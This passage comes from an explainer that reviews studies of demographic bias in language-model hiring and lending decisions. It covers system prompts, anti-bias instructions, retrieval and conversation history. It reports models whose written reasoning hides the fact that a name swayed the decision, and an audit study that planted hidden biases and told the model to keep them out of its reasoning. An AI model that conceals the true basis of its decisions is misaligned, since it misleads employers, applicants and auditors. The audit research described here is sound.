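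These are good arguments against permanently erasing race and gender from a model, but they are weaker against an edit that the deployer can switch on and off. The warehouse company could use such an edit for first-round screening, where an applicant's race has no legitimate bearing on the answer, and turn it off when the same model checks past decisions for discrimination. A hospital would have to justify the edit for each task.

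### Customers of closed models

A company that rents a closed model can't edit its activations. Karvonen and Marks also found gaps in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but could test their remedy only on open models.

Such a customer can still edit the case file. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models on Japanese résumés and found that all five favoured women. Removing the name eliminated nearly all of the effect, but instructing the models to disregard gender did not reduce it in any of them. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), instructions partly reduced race and gender bias, but both models tested still favoured Black people under all three instructions. The instructions also generally moved the answers further from those the models gave when the prompt omitted race and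 gender.

Removing names doesn't help when a college or club reveals the same information, and the activation edit had its main advantage in those cases. Developers of closed models could run the edit themselves and offer it as a setting to customers who use the models for hiring. Anthropic steered its own closed model in experiments in 2024, which shows that a developer has the necessary access.

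## Bias from system prompts and deployers' instructions

A company that rents a closed model still writes its own part of the system prompt. That text can state a demographic fact, for example about the user, or add ordinary context, such as a description of the company, that brings out a tendency the model has already learned. Many deployers also include an anti-bias instruction not to let demographic attributes affect the model's decision.

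### How the instructions stack

Neumann and colleagues give the example of a recipe service that uses its system prompt to instruct the model to suggest healthy recipes. A user who asks "What should I cook?" gets a healthy recipe without seeing the instruction. The system prompt applies throughout the conversation, while a user's request usually applies only to the next reply.

Markers in the input identify who wrote each part, and in post-training the model learns to give the developer's instructions the highest priority and the user's the lowest. Models can fail to follow this order, and Neumann and colleagues cite studies in which models struggled to follow complex system prompts, especially in long conversations.

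If the warehouse company finds a gap in its screener, it can't tell by reading its own prompt whether the cause is that prompt, the developer's hidden text or the two together. It can replace its prompt and rerun the paired audit, but the result holds only until the developer changes the hidden text.

### Telling the model who the user is

Some products put facts about the user in the system prompt so that the model can tailor its answers. Neumann and colleagues tested how this affects six commercial models, one large and one small from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They used 50 descriptors, such as "Christianity", "Socialist" and "Union Leader", based on the categories that European data protection law treats as especially sensitive. Each model received the user's identity in one of five ways.

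| Condition | System prompt | User's message |
|---|---|---|
| Default | "You are a helpful assistant" | No identity |
| System, explicit | Names the user's group and asks for answers "true to the nature of this identity" | No identity |
| System, implicit | Lists the user's likes, habits and values, with the same request | No identity |
| User, explicit | "You are a helpful assistant" | Names the user's own group |
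| User, implicit | "You are a helpful assistant" | Lists the user's own likes, habits and values |

The model then wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups, and a classifier scored how negative each description was. If s_ij is the score when a user from group i asks about group j, the bias for group j is the range across users:

B_j = max_i s_ij − min_i s_ij

Suppose descriptions of centrists score 0.1 for the user who gets the kindest version and 0.7 for the user who gets the harshest. The range is 0.6. Neumann and colleagues averaged the ranges over all the described groups, then subtracted the average for the user conditions from the average for the system conditions. A positive result means that descriptions varied more when the identity was in the system prompt. For explicit identities, the differences were:

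| Developer | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o) | −0.003 | 0.127 |
| Google (Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 0.062 | 0.197 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.227 | 0.335 |

When the system prompt identified the user as a nationalist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists often "lack the courage and conviction to take a firm stand". When the user's message contained the same information instead, it wrote that centrists draw ideas from both left and right.

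Neumann and colleagues attribute the difference to position, but the wording changed too. Only the system conditions included a request to stay "true to the nature of this identity", which is close to asking the model to adopt the user's point of view. Some outputs seem to follow that request. A few models wrote as if they belonged to the group, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered a question about organ transplants in imitation Black slang after the system prompt described the user as Black. Larger models may also show larger differences because they follow the request better. To separate position from wording, a study would need to test the identity in each position with and without the request.

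The finding still matters to deployers because a product that includes such a request will probably show the effect whatever the cause, and its users won't see why. But the range mostly measures how far a model adapts its opinions to its reader. It doesn't show that any group fares worse overall.

The second experiment tested decisions by having the models rank four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, on subjects from disaster response to legal rights. Neumann and colleagues compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. In the transplant scenario, Gemini ranked the cases A, C, B, D with the identity in the system prompt and A, B, C, D with it in the user's message. Five of the six pairs of cases are in the same order and one is reversed, so τ is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67.

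With explicit identities, system prompts moved the rankings further from the default than user messages did in every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku. With implicit cues, user messages had the larger effect in the large models. The identity belonged to the person asking, and the four cases stayed the same, so a low τ shows that the answer depended on who asked, but not that any group received less. Neumann and colleagues therefore go too far in describing these results as changes in how models allocate resources to demographic groups.

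A prompt can also give the model itself an identity. In Cook and Kazinnik's mortgage test, Mistral's racial gap reversed when the prompt changed the loan officer's race. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) compares recruiter roles in the prompt, including one that stresses fairness and a structured method. The roles also differ in experience and training, so the comparison can't show which part of the description matters. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares names, dialect, past dialogue and explicit labels as demographic cues, and reports that they lead to inconsistent conclusions. A deployer that tests its prompt with one kind of cue therefore can't assume the others would give the same result.

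### Anti-bias instructions in simple tests

The case for anti-bias instructions rests largely on early tests like the one in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023). The researchers, all at Anthropic, tested the company's Claude 2.0 on 70 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or grant parole. Each prompt described a person in about a paragraph, and "yes" was always the favourable answer. Varying the person's age, race and gender produced 9,450 prompts.

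"Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions" measured differences between demographic groups in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of "yes". On this scale, a difference of 1 raises a probability of 50% to 73%. The paper used log-odds because percentage points can hide bias when nearly everyone gets a "yes", since a group at 95% has little room to rise. Compared with a 60-year-old white man, Claude 2.0 favoured women and non-white people and disfavoured older people. The effects of race were smaller when the prompt indicated race only through a name.

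Tamkin and colleagues then added various instructions to the prompt, two of which reduced bias especially well. One told the model that discrimination was illegal, and the other asked it to decide as if it had seen a version of the profile without protected characteristics. The average bias score fell to about 0.15, equivalent to moving from 50% to 54%, while the decisions kept a correlation of about 0.92 with the originals. Emotional language increased the bias and a formal bulleted list reduced it, and scores varied about as much between prompt styles as between instructions. Tamkin and colleagues warned that longer inputs such as résumés might give different results.

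A high correlation with the original decisions isn't ideal evidence, because those decisions were biased. A better comparison is with the model's blinded answer, the one it gives when it really doesn't know the person's race or gender. Brian Christian and Matan Mazor made that comparison in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, using 65 scenarios adapted from the same dataset. The table shows the average distance from the blinded answer, in log-odds.

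| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

These distances can grow while the differences between groups shrink, because an instruction can shift the model's answer for everyone. Qwen, for example, became more likely to answer "yes" under all three. An employer that looked only at the gap between groups would miss this change in its hiring standard.

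### A company description brings the gap back

Karvonen and Marks tested two prompts on real résumés, each with one of four anti-bias instructions. The plain prompt described a screening task. The realistic one also named the employer, in this case Meta, and added the job's location and text from the company's public careers page. One instruction was a short legal reminder. Another, adapted from Tamkin and colleagues, warned against both favouring and disfavouring historically disadvantaged groups. A third asked the model to check for hidden assumptions, and the longest set out principles of fair hiring.

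The table gives the racial gap in percentage points. Positive numbers favour Black candidates.

| Model | Plain prompt, average | Realistic: legal reminder | Realistic: two-way warning | Realistic: hidden assumptions | Realistic: long statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 14.4 | 4.1 | 14.9 | 13.0 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 12.6 | 9.9 | 7.2 | 11.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
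| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.1 | 11.3 | 7.1 | 7.5 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 6.2 | 10.8 | 5.4 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 1.3 | 7.1 | 9.6 | 8.3 |

Mistral's average gap rose from 2 points to between 11 and 12, and the three commercial models reached averages of 6 to 9. No instruction worked best for every model. The two-way warning gave Mistral its smallest gap and Gemini one of its largest. The long statement had the highest average gap across the seven models, even though it includes a warning that a model might favour one group "even with good intentions". Each figure comes from only 220 to 240 pairs, so differences of a few points between instructions could be due to chance.

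Some of the increase in the gap came from the models becoming more selective. Mistral interviewed 87% of candidates with the plain prompt and 40% with the realistic one, and a high interview rate limits how large the gap can be. Measuring the gap in log-odds corrects for this. Based on the published interview rates, Mistral's gap with the plain prompt was about 0.17 in log-odds, which would be about 4 percentage points at the lower interview rate. The actual gap was nearly three times that, so the company description strengthened the model's preference as well as making it more visible.

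Karvonen and Marks then asked the models to write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering. They report that this removed the bias, but that it returned when the prompt described a highly competitive job and told the model to accept only roughly the top 10% of candidates. Gemini's results fit that account well, with average gaps of 8.4 points without reasoning, 0.1 with it, and 7.4 with the selective rule added. GPT-4o's results don't fit, since its gaps were 6.6, 3.9 and 4.6 points and hardly changed in log-odds, at about 0.27, 0.24 and 0.29. Reasoning mainly made GPT-4o more likely to accept candidates from every group. The Claude results are hard to compare because the reasoning tests used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gender gaps were usually smaller than racial ones, although GPT-4o favoured women by nearly 8 points on average under the selective rule.

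Karvonen and Marks suspected that the gaps favoured Black and female candidates because diversity language on Meta's careers page was interacting with the anti-bias instructions. They deleted the page's final section, which contained most of that language, and the gaps stayed about the same size in the three commercial models. That makes the careers page an unlikely explanation, although the remaining text still included principles such as "Serve everyone". Karvonen and Marks report no runs without an anti-bias instruction, so these instructions could still be contributing to the preference. Rerunning the audit without them would test this.

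The direction of the bias may also depend on the country and the task. *Algorithmic Bias as a Situated Practice*, presented in August 2026, used 385,395 Chinese job advertisements and found that women had 35% lower odds of selection than comparable men and gained less from high grades. The penalty on high-achieving women grew when the prompt simulated time pressure. But in the Japanese test reported in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, the models favored women even when scoring fit with Japanese workplace culture. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is newer than any model Karvonen and Marks tested, had the second-largest preference for women of the five models in the Japanese test.

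### Why the written reasoning did not reveal the bias

An employer may not be able to detect discrimination by reading a model's explanations. Karvonen and Marks tested Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it interviewed Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. Changing the name and pronouns changed the decision for 63 résumés, but they found no acknowledgement of race or gender in the model's reasoning for any of them.

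One of these résumés belonged to an engineer with a military background. When the name on it was Tamika Williams, the model noted that the experience was all in government but judged the skills transferable and recommended an interview. When the name was Todd Baker, the model noted the same background and decided that the candidate might not be in the top tier. Each explanation is reasonable by itself. Most borderline résumés contain enough strengths and weaknesses to justify either decision, so the model can give true reasons even when the name made the difference. A reviewer can see the problem only by comparing the two explanations.

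*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on hiring, lending and admissions decisions and found the same pattern more widely. It counted a bias as unstated if the model cited the attribute as a reason in at most 30% of the decisions that changed when the attribute did. In hiring, it found unstated gender or racial biases of about 3 to 5 points, all favouring women or Black candidates. In one lending case, two versions of an application differed only in a sentence about religion. Claude Sonnet 4 called the applicant's debt an insurmountable concern in one version and said good credit outweighed it in the other.

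Grok 4.1 Fast discussed demographics far more openly than GPT-4.1, mentioning one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. It sometimes counted an applicant's background as a strength and sometimes called it irrelevant. An employer that searched explanations for mentions of race would flag Grok and pass GPT-4.1, although both might be biased. Training a model to reason at length may not do much to reduce unstated biases. In the lending test, Arcuschin and colleagues found as many of them in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, as in a related model without that training.

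In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) found written reasoning somewhat more informative about bias. They gave five small open models multiple-choice questions designed to elicit stereotypes, and had a larger model judge whether the reasoning was biased. Biased reasoning correlated with biased answers in most categories, but the correlation was always below 0.6. The true link may be stronger, because the study counted every wrong answer as biased, including ordinary mistakes. The questions also named the groups outright, which makes a stereotype easier to spot than in a résumé where only a name signals race.

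When Rajwal and colleagues inserted unbiased reasoning into the prompt, all five models generally gave fairer answers, while biased reasoning led to less fair ones. But only asking for step-by-step reasoning helped some models and harmed others. Deployers can therefore try this request as a remedy, as long as they judge the result by the model's decisions.

### Auditing and disclosing the production prompt

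The most useful thing a deployer can do is run the paired audit with the exact prompt it uses in production, including the company description, the answer format and any rule about selectivity. Gao and colleagues found no significant gap in GPT-5.4-mini, but that result applies only to their own prompt. The commercial models that Karvonen and Marks tested looked nearly unbiased until the prompt included a company description.

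The audit needs enough pairs. If a share d of pairs get different decisions and the true gap is g, the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% level is roughly

n ≈ 7.84 × d / g²

If decisions differ in 10% of pairs, it takes about 2,000 pairs to detect a 2-point gap and about 220 to detect a 6-point gap. A deployer that finds a gap can remove one part of the prompt at a time, including the anti-bias instruction, and repeat the test. It should track the interview rate as well as the gap. Claude 4 Sonnet interviewed 59% of candidates with the legal reminder and 82% with the instruction about hidden assumptions, so the choice of instruction affected far more applicants than the racial gap did.

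An employer that can't find a safe wording can have the model judge a redacted file. Christian and Mazor gave their models a tool for sending a question to a fresh copy of themselves with race and gender removed. When the researchers supplied the blinded copy's answer, both models usually adopted it, and the significant demographic differences disappeared. When the models could choose whether to use the tool, they did so in at most 35% of cases, and almost never when told only not to discriminate. Having the deployer's software redact every file is more reliable, though proxies such as colleges would still get through without an activation edit.

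A deployer also can't list in advance every attribute that might matter. Arcuschin and colleagues developed a method in which one model reads a few sample files and proposes attributes to test. For each attribute, the method creates pairs of files that differ in it and compares the resulting decisions, which requires no access to the weights. The method found that QwQ-32B preferred candidates who spoke Spanish for a job that didn't call for Spanish. To check the method, the researchers planted biases in a model's system prompt and told the model to keep them out of its reasoning. The method detected 34 of the 40 hidden biases. It can miss any attribute that the first model doesn't propose.

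Outsiders can't repeat these tests without the prompt. Neumann and colleagues argue that audits should cover system prompts and that the people affected should have a way to get them reviewed. But a system prompt that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service suggested to deployers told the model to decline requests for its rules because they were "confidential and permanent". Publishing the prompt would help, but an auditor also needs to run it on the same version of the model, since nothing in an ordinary careers page looks discriminatory. A deployer that wants to keep its wording secret could let an auditor do this in confidence and publish the gap, the interview rate and the date of the test.

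## Bias from retrieved documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model uses retrieved documents to answer a request. These documents are harder for a deployer to check than its own system prompt, which it can read from start to finish. They change with every request, and their writers may never have expected a model to use them.

Bias can enter it at four steps. The collection itself may be lopsided, for example if most of the warehouse company's write-ups of successful supervisors are about men. The embedder may place a request about leadership closer to those write-ups than to equally relevant ones about women. Ranking then determines which few documents reach the model, and in what order. Finally, the model reads them, and may follow them closely or hardly at all. (Many memory features fetch stored notes with the same machinery, and some hiring tools use an embedder to rank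 the résumés themselves.)

Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured bias at several of these steps on a scale from −1 (all men) to 1 (all women). One question asked for a philosopher whose work had impact, with Plato and Susanne Langer as the possible answers. The collection of biographies scored −0.49, but the top document for each question averaged −0.80, so retrieval increased the bias toward men. Llama 3.1 8B was almost neutral without documents, at −0.07, but matched the documents' score of −0.80 when given the top one. The researchers had instructed the model to answer from the documents, and a looser prompt might produce a smaller effect.

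In a hiring tool, the request usually includes the résumé, and therefore the name, so the tool could retrieve different documents for two files that differ only in the name. An auditor can check by running the paired audit twice, once with retrieval working normally and once with the same documents supplied for both versions of each file. If the gap disappears in the second run, it came from the software retrieving different documents for the two groups. Any remaining gap has another cause, which could be the shared documents themselves, such as a guideline that favours men.

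### A linear model of the whole system

Kim and colleagues, who offset a language model's bias by biasing the embedder the other way, describe the system with one equation:

system bias = s × embedder bias + model bias + error

The embedder bias is the average lean of the top document for each question, so it includes any lean in the collection. The model bias is the lean of the answers when the model gets no documents. The sensitivity, s, is how much the lean of the answers changes for each unit of change in the lean of the documents. If s is 1, both change by the same amount, and if s is 0, the documents' lean has no effect on the lean of the answers.

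To test the equation, Kim and colleagues wrote questions with both male and female correct answers, such as a request for a famous record-breaking athlete, and political questions with one liberal and one conservative answer. They then fine-tuned a small embedder (109 million parameters) to rank documents about women or documents with conservative views higher. By varying the training, they produced 120 embedders, 60 for gender and 60 for politics. They chose 20 from each set, spaced evenly across the range of bias, and connected each to six language models, making 240 systems. In all six models, system bias rose roughly linearly with embedder bias.

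Take Llama 3.1 8B on the gender questions, where −1 again means all men. The model scored −0.52 without documents, the original embedder scored −0.25, and the two together scored −0.62. According to the fitted line, the system would reach zero with an embedder bias of +0.38. These figures imply a sensitivity of roughly

s ≈ (0 + 0.62) / (0.38 + 0.25) ≈ 0.98

so the answers followed the documents almost one for one. A neutral embedder would still have left the system at about −0.37. The best embedder therefore has to lean towards women, to cancel the model's lean towards men. Kim and colleagues found the same for most of the models, including one with 405 billion parameters.

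The error term is large. Without it, a system with a neutral embedder would be exactly as biased as the model alone, but here the system scores −0.37 and the model −0.52. The difference is greater for politics, where −1 means always liberal: Llama 8B scored −0.85 alone, and the published figures imply about −0.24 with a neutral embedder. Kim and colleagues attribute the error to factors such as the documents' quality and relevance. Almost any document seems to weaken the model's own preference, whichever way the document leans. A deployer therefore has to try several embedders with its own model and fit the line, rather than measure the embedder and the model separately and add up the results.

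The models were more sensitive to the documents on gender than on politics. By the same rough calculation, Llama 8B's sensitivity was 0.98 for gender and 0.60 for politics, and Gemma 2 27B's was 0.83 and about 0.1. Kim and colleagues suggest that developers have trained models to avoid stereotypes about pronouns and occupations, but not to balance the famous people they name. On politics, Qwen 2 7B leaned so strongly and was so insensitive to the documents that no embedder could bring its bias to zero. The best embedder for politics also varied a lot between models, with a bias of −0.22 for Gemma 2 27B and 0.53 for Mistral 7B, so a deployer that switches models would have to tune the embedder again.

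Changes to the collection mattered less. Kim and colleagues built a collection with 176 documents about men and 176 about women, then varied the proportions. The embedder that worked best with equal numbers still worked best after small shifts, but larger shifts changed the system's bias in proportion to their size.

The score is an average over many questions, so a system that always named Rosa Parks for civil rights and a man for physics could score zero without ever varying its answers. The questions also concern representation, and none requires the model to make a decision about an applicant.

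### Several documents at once

Kim and colleagues gave the model one document per question, but most products supply several. Zhao and colleagues extended the equation by giving each position in the list its own weight:

system bias = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + wₖEₖ + model bias + error

E₁ is the average lean of the documents in first place, and w₁ is how strongly the model responds to that position. Suppose the first position has a weight of 0.5, the second 0.2, and the model's own bias is −0.3. If the first document is always about a woman (+1) and the second about a man (−1), the system's bias is 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0. Reversing the order of the same documents gives −0.5 + 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.6.

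To estimate how much each document position actually influences a model, Zhao and colleagues controlled which group's document went in each position and tried up to 243 combinations per model. On political questions, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B relied most on the first documents, Mistral 7B on the first and last, and Qwen 2.5 7B on all of them about equally. On gender, Qwen relied more on the later documents. Each position had less influence as the number of documents grew.

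With five documents, some of the equation's gender weights were negative, meaning that a document about a woman placed in one of those positions moved the answers slightly towards men. Zhao and colleagues suggest that redundant or conflicting text might cause this. The equation's poor fit could be another reason, since it explained at least 98.7% of the variation in gender bias in every model with two documents, but only 39.8% in Gemma with five. Gemma also refused many of the questions.

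### Does retrieval make a model more biased?

Studies disagree about bias from retrieved documents, partly because they use very different documents. In *No Free Lunch*, Hu, Guan and colleagues (2024) varied the share of biased documents in their collections from none to all. A 20% share was enough to make the models of the time give more biased answers, and larger shares generally increased the bias.

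More surprisingly, Hu and colleagues found some harm even from document collections they had cleaned of bias. Part of their evidence comes from BBQ, the test designed to elicit stereotyped answers, where the right reply to many questions is that there isn't enough information. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini gave that reply less often when they had documents to draw on, which gave them more chances to pick the stereotype. The retrieved documents were themselves BBQ questions with answers, so the models may have been copying examples that usually named someone. Ordinary documents might not have this effect.

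*Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala, 2025) tested 16 models with collections of stereotyped sentences, counter-stereotyped sentences, or both. The table shows results for the BBQ gender questions that lack enough information to answer. Each figure is the percentage of stereotyped answers minus the percentage of counter-stereotyped ones.

| Model | No documents | Stereotyped | Mixed | Counter-stereotyped |
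|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 5.2 | 14.5 | 11.3 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.7 | 14.7 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.0 | 24.0 | 15.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | −0.5 | 12.2 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| o4-mini | 2.1 | 9.7 | 7.2 | 4.8 |

Stereotyped documents increased the bias in every model, including large ones that had almost none to begin with. The documents had much less effect when the question contained enough information to answer it. In hiring, they may therefore matter less for applicants who are clearly qualified or clearly unqualified, but many applicants fall in between. Three documents were enough to raise bias sharply, and adding more than five made little further difference, probably because the later ones were less relevant.

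The paper states that counter-stereotyped documents reduced bias in every model, but o4-mini's bias score rose from 2.1 to 4.8. The confidence intervals overlap, so the increase could be due to chance. It could also be the effect Hu and colleagues described, in which a model given any documents is more likely to commit to an answer.

Ordinary text gave a different result. Parihar and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, supplied Llama 3 8B with passages from Wikipedia articles or from C4, the collection of web text. The model filled a blank in a sentence with either a stereotyped word or a counter-stereotyped one, and the score for each sentence was

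max(0, log P(stereotyped word) − log P(counter-stereotyped word))

The overall bias score was 2.72 without documents, 2.33 with Wikipedia and 2.31 with web text. With natural logarithms, a score of 2.72 means the stereotyped word is about 15 times as probable as the other, and 2.33 means about 10 times. Bias fell in nine of ten categories and rose in the tenth, socioeconomic status. It also fell on two other tests.

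Planted stereotypes should affect a model differently from encyclopaedia articles, but that can't fully explain the difference in results. In *The Other Side of the Coin*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) also gave Llama 3 8B text from Wikipedia and the web, and it became more biased. It agreed with 5.9% of 1,000 stereotyped statements without documents and 15% to 25% with documents. The statements came from CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs that Parihar and Cheng also used.

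Because the models and documents are so similar, the conflict most likely comes from the form of the question. The fill-in-the-blank test forces a choice between two words, while the agreement test lets the model object, as post-training has taught it to do. Documents may weaken the learned stereotype, which would lower the score on a forced choice. They may also weaken the trained habit of objecting, which would raise agreement with stereotypes. Zhao and colleagues have evidence that documents weaken this habit. Without documents, Gemma refused 96.8% of their gender questions and Mistral refused all of them. With one document, the refusal rates were 14.5% and 0.9%. They scored a refusal as zero bias, so measured bias had to rise once the models began to answer and favoured one group.

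Retrieval also affects models differently. Parihar and Cheng found that Mistral 7B became slightly more biased on the test where Llama became less so, going from 1.41 to 1.47 with Wikipedia and 1.56 with web text. Zhang, Li and colleagues conclude that retrieval tends to make small models less fair and large ones fairer. Llama 3 70B's agreement with stereotypes fell from 5.9% to between 3.3% and 4.9%, while a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's rose from 2.3% to as much as 57.1%. Slanted documents can still bias large models, such as the 72-billion-parameter Qwen in the table.

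A better predictor of retrieval's effect may be whether the documents are more biased than the model. Llama 3.1 8B had a strong liberal lean in Zhao and colleagues' political test (−0.72), and one document from a balanced collection reduced it to −0.30. The same model was nearly neutral on gender until it received documents that were mostly about men. If an employer's files record years of lopsided hiring, retrieving them will probably make the model more biased.

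### Reasoning over retrieved documents

The fall in bias that Parihar and Cheng observed did not survive a request for step-by-step reasoning. Asking for reasoning without documents barely changed Llama's score, from 2.72 to 2.77. With both reasoning and documents, the score rose to 3.41 for Wikipedia and 3.53 for web text. For Wikipedia, the interaction is

3.41 − 2.77 − 2.33 + 2.72 = 1.03

so the harm comes from the combination, and an audit that tested reasoning and retrieval separately would have missed it.

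Parihar and Cheng think reasoning leads the model to state justifications based on stereotypes. They also found that about 75% of the words in the model's explanations appeared in the retrieved documents, and they take this as a sign that the documents shaped the reasoning. This is weak evidence, since common words appear in almost any long text.

Part of the increase may come from how the score is calculated. Sentences in which the model prefers the counter-stereotyped word count as zero, so the score can rise when the model only becomes more confident. Suppose a model leans towards the stereotype by 2 in half the sentences and against it by 2 in the rest. Its average score is 1. If reasoning doubles its confidence in every answer, the average becomes 2, although the model still favours neither side. Reporting how often the model preferred the stereotyped word would show whether it had shifted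 towards the stereotype or only become more confident.

Other results suggest that reasoning isn't always harmful. Brief reasoning narrowed some of the hiring gaps that Karvonen and Marks found, though their test had no retrieval. With stereotyped documents, o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, became about 8 points more biased, compared with about 9 for GPT-3.5-turbo and about 13 for Qwen 72B. A deployer that turns on reasoning should repeat its audit with retrieval running.

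### Remedies and their costs

The table gives one result for each of the main remedies. The bias scores use different scales, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Remedy | Model and test | Bias before | Bias after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter out biased documents | Llama 3 8B, agreement with stereotypes | 25.0% | 4.2% | Correct answers fell from 21.4% to 21.0% |
| Train the embedder to fetch documents that lead to fair answers | Llama 3 8B, agreement with stereotypes | 25.0% | 22.0% | None (21.4% to 21.5%) |
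| Bias the embedder the other way | Llama 3.1 8B, gender of people named | −0.62 | 0 (fitted line) | Retrieval accuracy fell from 0.526 to 0.519 |
| Select documents for balance | Llama 3.1 8B, gender, two documents | −0.80 | 0.02 | Relevance fell from 1 to 0.89 |
| Summarise documents first | GPT-3.5-turbo, BBQ gender questions | 14.5 | 6.4 | An extra model call; no reported loss of accuracy |

In Zhang, Li and colleagues' filter, the model first judges whether each document could introduce bias, then restores any rejected document that is essential to the answer. In the table, the result after filtering (4.2%) is close to the result with no documents (5.9%), and in one of their examples the filter removed every retrieved document. It seems to work largely by switching retrieval off when the subject is sensitive. This doesn't help when the documents reduce bias, as they did for GPT-4o mini,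 which agreed with 29.8% of the stereotypes without documents, 22.6% with them, and 25.6% after filtering.

How well the filter works also depends on the model running it. Mistral 7B's agreement with stereotypes rose from 39.6% to 42.6% when it filtered its own web pages. The small effect on accuracy in the table was measured on general questions about subjects such as sport and finance, so filtering could reduce accuracy more on sensitive questions. Removing only the best-known kinds of bias isn't enough either. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave more biased answers about race when its documents were fair about race but biased about nationality or sexual orientation.

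Reranking, which reorders the fetched documents, does little to reduce bias if it considers only relevance. Hu and colleagues fetched ten documents, kept the five that a reranker scored highest, and saw no significant change in bias. Kim and colleagues tried picking at random from the top three or eight documents, but this didn't help either because nearly all of them leaned the same way.

Zhao and colleagues' method, FARO, reranks with the groups in mind. It takes the 20 most relevant documents for each question and chooses which to use, and in what order, by maximising

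total relevance − μ × predicted system bias

The method predicts bias from the position weights, and μ sets how strongly it pushes against that bias. The software tries 81 values of μ, positive and negative, and keeps the most relevant selection with a predicted bias between −0.1 and 0.1. When the researchers gave the models the selected documents, the actual bias fell within that range in 17 of 24 settings. Gemma's bias fell outside the range in all three political settings, and Qwen's overshot it in one, going from −0.38 to 0.14.

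How much relevance is lost depends on the document collection. With two documents per question, Llama lost under 2% of the possible relevance on politics, where the collection was balanced, but 11% on gender, where relevant documents about women were scarcer. Relevance is only a stand-in for accuracy, which could not be measured because the questions had no single right answer. The method also needs a group label for every document. Labelling is simple for a biography but harder for a hiring guideline, which may favour men without describing any.

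Summarising was the strongest remedy Hu and colleagues tested. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala asked GPT-3.5-turbo for a short, neutral summary without stereotypes, and bias fell in all four models they tried, though in Qwen 2.5 7B it fell only from 24.0 to 18.3. They report that accuracy on BBQ didn't suffer and sometimes improved. But BBQ questions come with the facts needed to answer them, so a summary could drop important details from the documents with little effect on accuracy. A screener that relies on a long job description could lose more accuracy.

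Biasing the embedder takes little compute, since Kim and colleagues trained each one in under two hours on a single graphics processor. Retrieval accuracy, measured by how relevant the top document was, hardly changed for gender but fell from 0.526 to 0.481 for Llama 8B on politics. They also tried pushing each request's vector towards the word "female", which needs no training but cut retrieval accuracy to about 0.42 for most models. The other embedder remedy in the table, also from Zhang, Li and colleagues, barely helped Llama 3 8B but cut the 1-billion-parameter model's agreement with stereotypes from 57.1% to 24.2%.

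Changes to the prompt or the weights can fail to remedy bias when the retrieved documents are biased. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala tried a prompt that replaces social attributes with placeholders, then repeats the question with an instruction to ignore stereotypes. Without documents, it cut Qwen 2.5 7B's bias from 10.0 to 0.7. With stereotyped documents, it cut Qwen's bias only from 24.0 to 23.0, although it reduced GPT-3.5-turbo's to zero. Preference training with DPO reduced Qwen's bias to 21.7 with the same documents. The researchers recommend DPO as the more robust remedy, but summarising the documents reduced Qwen's bias more and doesn't require access to the weights.

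## Bias from conversation history and stored memory

The recruiter and the model both add to the accumulated context as the recruiter uses the screener. This context can include earlier turns and stored notes. If the model works as an agent, taking a series of actions with little supervision, the context can also include a record of its past decisions and their outcomes.

### Earlier turns in one conversation

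Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, measured how one earlier message changes a model's decisions. They gave eight models the same decisions to make with no earlier message, after a neutral message, and after a message in which the user reasoned in a biased way. They studied nine cognitive biases, such as over-optimistic planning. Only one, favouring one's own group, is close to demographic bias, but the design would work for any kind of bias.

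Llama 3.1 8B's average bias, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.350 with no earlier message, 0.436 after a neutral one and 0.401 after a biased one. The user's biased reasoning therefore lowered the score compared with a neutral message, but without that comparison, the rise of 0.051 over no message would have been wrongly attributed to the biased reasoning. The neutral message raised bias in seven of the eight models and lowered it in Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 0.393 to 0.293. A message showing one bias did not make that bias more likely in the model's decisions.

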